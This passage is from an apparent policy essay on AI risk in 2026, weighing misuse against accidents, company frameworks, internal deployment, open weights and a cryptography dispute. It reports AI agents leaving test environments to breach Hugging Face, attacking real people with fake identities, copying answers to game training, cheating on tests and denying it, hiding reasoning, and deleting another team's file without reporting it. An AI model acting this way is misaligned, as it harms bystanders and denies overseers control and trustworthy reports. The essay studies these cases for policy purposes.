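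The kind of evidence differs by risk. AI-assisted fraud and fake sexual images have real victims, though there is little systematic data on how many. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI in their attacks. The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make such a weapon. Everyday errors, such as invented facts and faulty code, are common and easy to observe. For loss of control, the experts relied largely on laboratory studies, in which models increasingly detected that they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests. They judged that the systems of the time were not capable of causing a serious loss of control.

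Policymakers who wait for real victims will therefore tend to act on fraud first and loss of control last. This order may not match the harm each could eventually do. In July 2026, a few months after the review was published, evidence from models began to appear outside the laboratory.

### A misuse test that caused an accident

That month the UK institute gave AI agents a series of hacking challenges. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. One agent used fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Nobody is thought to have been harmed.

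The institute had allowed the agents to use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. This setup is a reasonable way to find out how much help a determined criminal could get from a model, but it also removed some of the protection for bystanders. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents to try unusual methods. Nobody had told them to stay off the open internet, and no system monitored them while they worked.

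The institute has since decided that testers should justify any internet access, watch tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. It could not say when the agents understood that their targets were real, but these precautions do not depend on knowing that.

### Company frameworks

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company must do when a model reaches each one. The main frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

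| Company | Thresholds for misuse | Thresholds for the model's own conduct | What a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement, in part | Safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development at the "critical" level |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Reasoning that could undermine human control, and automated AI research, in part | A review of the safety case before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use |
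| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage, and automated research, in part | Stronger safeguards and a published assessment of the remaining risk |

Thresholds for AI research fall partly under misuse and partly under accident. A rival or hostile state could steal a model that is good at AI research, and the developer's own staff could use it to build new systems faster than anyone can check them.

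Thresholds for misuse are generally easier to apply. A tester can check whether a model helps a novice with a step in making a weapon. It is harder to measure whether a model would undermine its developer, especially if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that loss of control now appears in laws and in some companies' policies, although there is no shared understanding of what it means in practice.

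Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 because the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's critical cyber threshold. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach it. The company decided to release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Choosing trusted users is a measure against misuse, but it would make little difference if the model went beyond its instructions while a trusted tester was using it.

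In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Any pause would have been voluntary. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports criticism of the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

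### Keeping a model inside the company

A company that finds a model too dangerous to sell can restrict it to its own staff. This works well against most misuse, because outsiders cannot ask the model for help with a weapon and the company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. But if the company claims that withholding the model makes it safe in general, it is treating a remedy for misuse as a remedy for accidents too.

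The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this is a problem, because keeping the main model involved from the public did not prevent it. OpenAI's agents were working on hacking tests when they got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model available only inside the company.

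OpenAI also found that its training might have encouraged such behaviour. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. Nobody had asked for a model that breaks into things, so if risks are classified by intent, this was an accident.

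Companies rely heavily on models they have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. A model used this way can do damage that no outside user could, since it may have access to the company's code and help produce the training data for later models.

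The issue became more pressing in November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the more than two dozen sources Mills cited, the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, which would prevent those models from being misused or causing accidents.

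An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Mills's sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, but Anthropic accepted their main point about internal use.

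If a developer cannot control a model, withholding it is better than releasing it, because customers would run it in far more places, often with weaker monitoring, and criminals would also gain access. But even if the company withholds the model, it still has to restrict what the model can reach internally or stop running it.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Evidence about a model's own behaviour can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

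This is evidence that companies hold back models for reasons other than fear of criminals. OpenAI gave up a planned product shortly before its expected stock market listing, although another accident like the Hugging Face break-in would have damaged its reputation unusually badly. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model despite the same test results. Shelving the release also protected only customers and the people their agents might affect, since it did not by itself limit how OpenAI's own staff used the model.

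### How often agents cheat

Outsiders can now compare some of these behaviours across companies. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores misuse and agents' own conduct separately. The conduct test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The test uses 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

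OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

For some models, Gray Swan also gives the chance that a single attempt will get past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

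| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards fail | Biological safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on every measure, which might mean that a careful company does better against both accidents and misuse. But the size of the gaps varies by measure. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, while its biological safeguards failed only about twice as often. A customer who wants an agent to manage files should look at the first column, and a government worried about terrorism should look at the other two. An average of all three would be less useful to either.

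A model that cheats on harmless tasks could also cheat when more is at stake. This is the usual reason for taking such cheating seriously, and it is the point of the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions some evidence for it, an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. Gray Swan's rates still cannot be used to predict how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary work, where there may be fewer chances to cheat and more people checking.

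The tests also depend on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. In July the UK institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A tester who relied on a model's own account would have missed much of the cheating.

### Open model weights

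Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute warns that this makes many safeguards unworkable, because a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer also cannot cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Keeping the weights private is therefore mainly a measure against misuse.

For accidents, the case is more balanced. Outsiders who have the weights can examine how the model works, repeat the developer's safety tests and look for faults the developer missed or did not disclose. The Columbia Convening's proceedings on openness and AI safety make this argument. A hospital can also keep running a version it has tested, whereas the supplier of a closed model may change it without warning.

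However, access to the weights does not make a model reliable. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests, though two closed models were worse. Fixes for open models are also harder to distribute, because nobody can make people replace the copies they have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once. Since downloaded copies, like a published recipe for a virus, cannot be recalled, release is a much bigger decision for open models than for closed ones.

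A developer could let vetted researchers study a model's weights on the developer's computers. This would provide some of the accident-prevention benefit of releasing the weights publicly, without making misuse easier. The researchers would need to be free to publish what they find, because otherwise the developer would still decide which faults the public hears about.

The AI Security Institute is also studying ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release, for example by filtering the training data. If this worked, developers could publish the weights of a model that contained little information about making weapons. Removing that information would not reduce the risk of accidents, such as the model deleting the wrong file.

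### The cryptography dispute

In early December 2026, the question of what to withhold expanded from AI models to discoveries made with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses that AI had helped them find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

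In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a rival finds the same weakness first, a pause will have left defenders less time to replace the affected systems.

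The disagreement resembles the 2011 dispute over bird flu, when officials monitoring the virus needed the same details that a weapon-maker would want. Cryptography has the advantage that programmers can replace a weak code once they know about it. But replacement can take years, so publishing everything at once would help attackers before most users were safe. Researchers usually compromise by warning the people who maintain the affected systems first and publishing later. This compromise requires the research to continue, at least until someone has found and tested a replacement.

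Secrecy and safeguards against malicious users do not prevent every harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited software flaws without anyone telling them to attack the company. An agent that knows of a weakness in a widely used code might also exploit it without being told to, so the companies also need to control what their own agents can do with the findings.

### What falls between the tests

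Ordinary agent errors get the least attention. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The agent had no dangerous knowledge, and nobody was trying to misuse it. Neither the company thresholds in the table above nor a classified test of hacking ability would apply. Gray Swan counts such an event as cheating, and the UK institute's work on societal resilience might detect the effects if enough businesses had the same problem.

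Internal use of AI models gets more attention than it did a year ago, but mostly from the companies themselves. The American testing period comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company may never enter it. Google DeepMind's reviews before some large-scale internal uses are better suited to accident risk, because a model can cause an accident as soon as staff start running it.

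Negligent deployment is harder to test for, because the fault lies in what people do with the test results. A business could read that a cheap model cheats in half its runs and still give it control of customer records. Developers can be careless too. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity to OpenAI on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

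The public knows about the missed warnings because OpenAI investigated the incident and published the results. The United States has no independent body that investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. The states may be right to consider penalties, but penalties could make the next company less candid in its report.
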